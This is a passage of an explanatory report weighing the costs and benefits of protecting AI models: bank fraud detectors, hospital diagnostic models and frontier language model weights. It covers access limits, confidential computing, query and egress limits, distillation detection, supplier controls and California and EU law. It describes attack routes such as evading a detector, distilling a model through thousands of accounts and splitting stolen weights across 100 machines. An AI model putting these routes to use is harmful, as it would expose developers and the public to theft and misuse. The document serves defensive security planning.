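| What to protect first | Integrity of decisions | Confidentiality of patients' records | Confidentiality of weights |

The bank's largest expected loss comes from evasion, which costs $40,000 a day until the bank notices, or $3.6 million over 90 days. Theft of the weights matters mainly because it would help criminals practice evasion. Checking 5,000 randomly chosen payments by hand each month, at $5 each, would cost the bank $300,000 a year. If these checks cut the time to discovery from 90 days to 30, they would save $1.2 million a year. Encrypting the weights would cost $50,000 a year and save at most $12,000. These estimates assume that the training data contains no card numbers or names. If it does, a leak could cost many times more, and the bank might need to protect the data first.

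Few people would profit from corrupting the hospital's model, and anyone already inside its network could edit a patient's record instead. Many criminals would want the records, however. Keeping them in one restricted system might cost $60,000 a year and halve the risk of a leak, which would reduce the expected loss by $125,000. The hospital could also test the model for memorisation and consider differential privacy before sharing it. Ranking the records above the model's integrity depends on radiologists continuing to check every scan. If the model made diagnoses alone and manipulation could cause $50 million of harm, protecting its integrity would matter as much as protecting the records, even at the same 0.5% chance.

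For the language model, the $2.05 billion is $50 million in lost income for the developer plus $2 billion in harm to other people, for instance from cyberattacks that use the stolen model. If the harm to others is left out, the expected loss from theft falls to $1.5 million a year, and outages become the larger problem. A developer that considers only its own profits may therefore spend much less on protecting its weights than the public would want. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories' spending on security does not match what they say about risk. One reason may be that the laboratories do not pay for the harm to others.

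The $2 billion figure would be lower if a free model could do nearly the same things, and higher if the model were unreleased and unusually good at breaking into computers.

### Fewer people with access

Some of RAND's experts thought the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

In a hypothetical company, 1,000 employees can copy a model's weights, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of stealing them or letting an attacker use their account. The chance of at least one theft is then 9.5% a year. Restricting access to 30 employees would reduce this to 0.3%. If the restriction took up an hour of each of the 1,000 employees' 40-hour weeks, and each employee cost the company $1.3 million a year, as Anthropic's do on average, the lost time would be worth $32.5 million a year. The restriction would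 then be worthwhile if a theft would cost more than about $350 million.

Developers can let researchers work with a model without being able to copy it by having them send queries or training jobs through a program that never returns the weights. RAND makes such restricted interfaces a central part of SL3. The program then becomes an important target, so it should be small, simple and closely monitored.

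### Encryption while the model is running

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or on a network, but the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware. The hardware first provides a signed record of the software it is running, and the weights' owner releases the decryption key only if that software is on an approved list. An administrator at a cloud company can then run the machine without being able to read the weights.

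RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a good next step, but in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for widespread use. It does not help if the approved software has a flaw that lets an attacker send the weights out. An attacker with physical access to the machine may also be able to defeat it.

Suppose the developer in the table spends $300 million a year on inference and encryption slows its chips by 5%. Replacing the lost capacity costs about $15 million. If encryption cuts the annual chance of theft from 3% to 2%, it prevents $20.5 million of expected harm, but only $500,000 of that would fall on the developer. The company would have reason to pay only if it cared about other people's losses or had a legal duty to reduce them. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli report on the Financial Times story, also notes that better security could be very expensive for the laboratories.

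### Limits and monitoring

Query limits work best when each query is risky or expensive for the attacker. A bank can block a card after a few suspicious payments and hide the model's exact scores, which makes copying the model much slower. Limits work less well against distillers with thousands of accounts. The accounts Anthropic described in February averaged about 670 exchanges each. A cap of 100 exchanges a day would have delayed the average account by a week at most, and would have annoyed programmers who legitimately send more.

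Detection therefore has to connect accounts that behave alike, and false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, and 24,000 of them belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers would flag about 121,000 accounts, and 82% of them would be honest. A developer that blocked them all would lose a lot of business. It could instead ask for proof of identity or have staff review the most suspicious groups.

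Limits on outgoing data can be much stricter than the 10 megabits a second in the earlier example. A machine that produces 5,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs to send out only 20 kilobytes a second. At that rate, sending out a terabyte of weights would take 19 months. But a thief who controlled 100 machines could take a different piece from each and finish in six days, so the developer also needs to monitor the total sent by all machines. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

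### Supplier controls

The Fireworks breaches showed how a supplier's weakness can expose its customers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the unauthorised users of Anthropic's Mythos model also got in through a contractor's access. At SL3, RAND expects a developer's supply chain to be as secure as the developer itself.

Checking suppliers takes staff time, delays purchases and may rule out the cheapest option. A small hospital is unlikely to be able to audit a large cloud company, but it can control what it hands over. It can remove names from records, issue keys that expire when a job ends, and delete the supplier's copy afterwards. These measures cost little and limit the damage even if the supplier's defences fail completely.

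Frontier developers also rent much of their computing from other companies, so they need to decide in their threat models whether those companies' executives and technicians count as insiders. If they do, contracts and background checks are unlikely to be enough, and the case for confidential computing is much stronger.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. They face fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by planning only for criminals, as long as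 it described that plan accurately and followed it. It would have to report stolen weights only if the theft led to death or injury.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure (Article 55). The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The $94 million model in the earlier examples took 5 × 10²⁵, so it would be above the European threshold but below California's unless later training doubled the total. The requirement has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

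"Adequate" is vague, but a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 makes it more specific. A company that signs the code must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. It must report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it, even if no one was hurt. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. RAND excludes published models by the same reasoning.

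Banks and hospitals mostly have other rules to follow. The AI Act exempts fraud detection from its list of high-risk uses, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to identify the systems that support their important functions, assess the risks and keep a register of technology suppliers. The GDPR requires hospitals to protect patients' data with security appropriate to the risk. Many diagnostic models will also count as high-risk under the AI Act, which requires their makers to guard against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Those duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.
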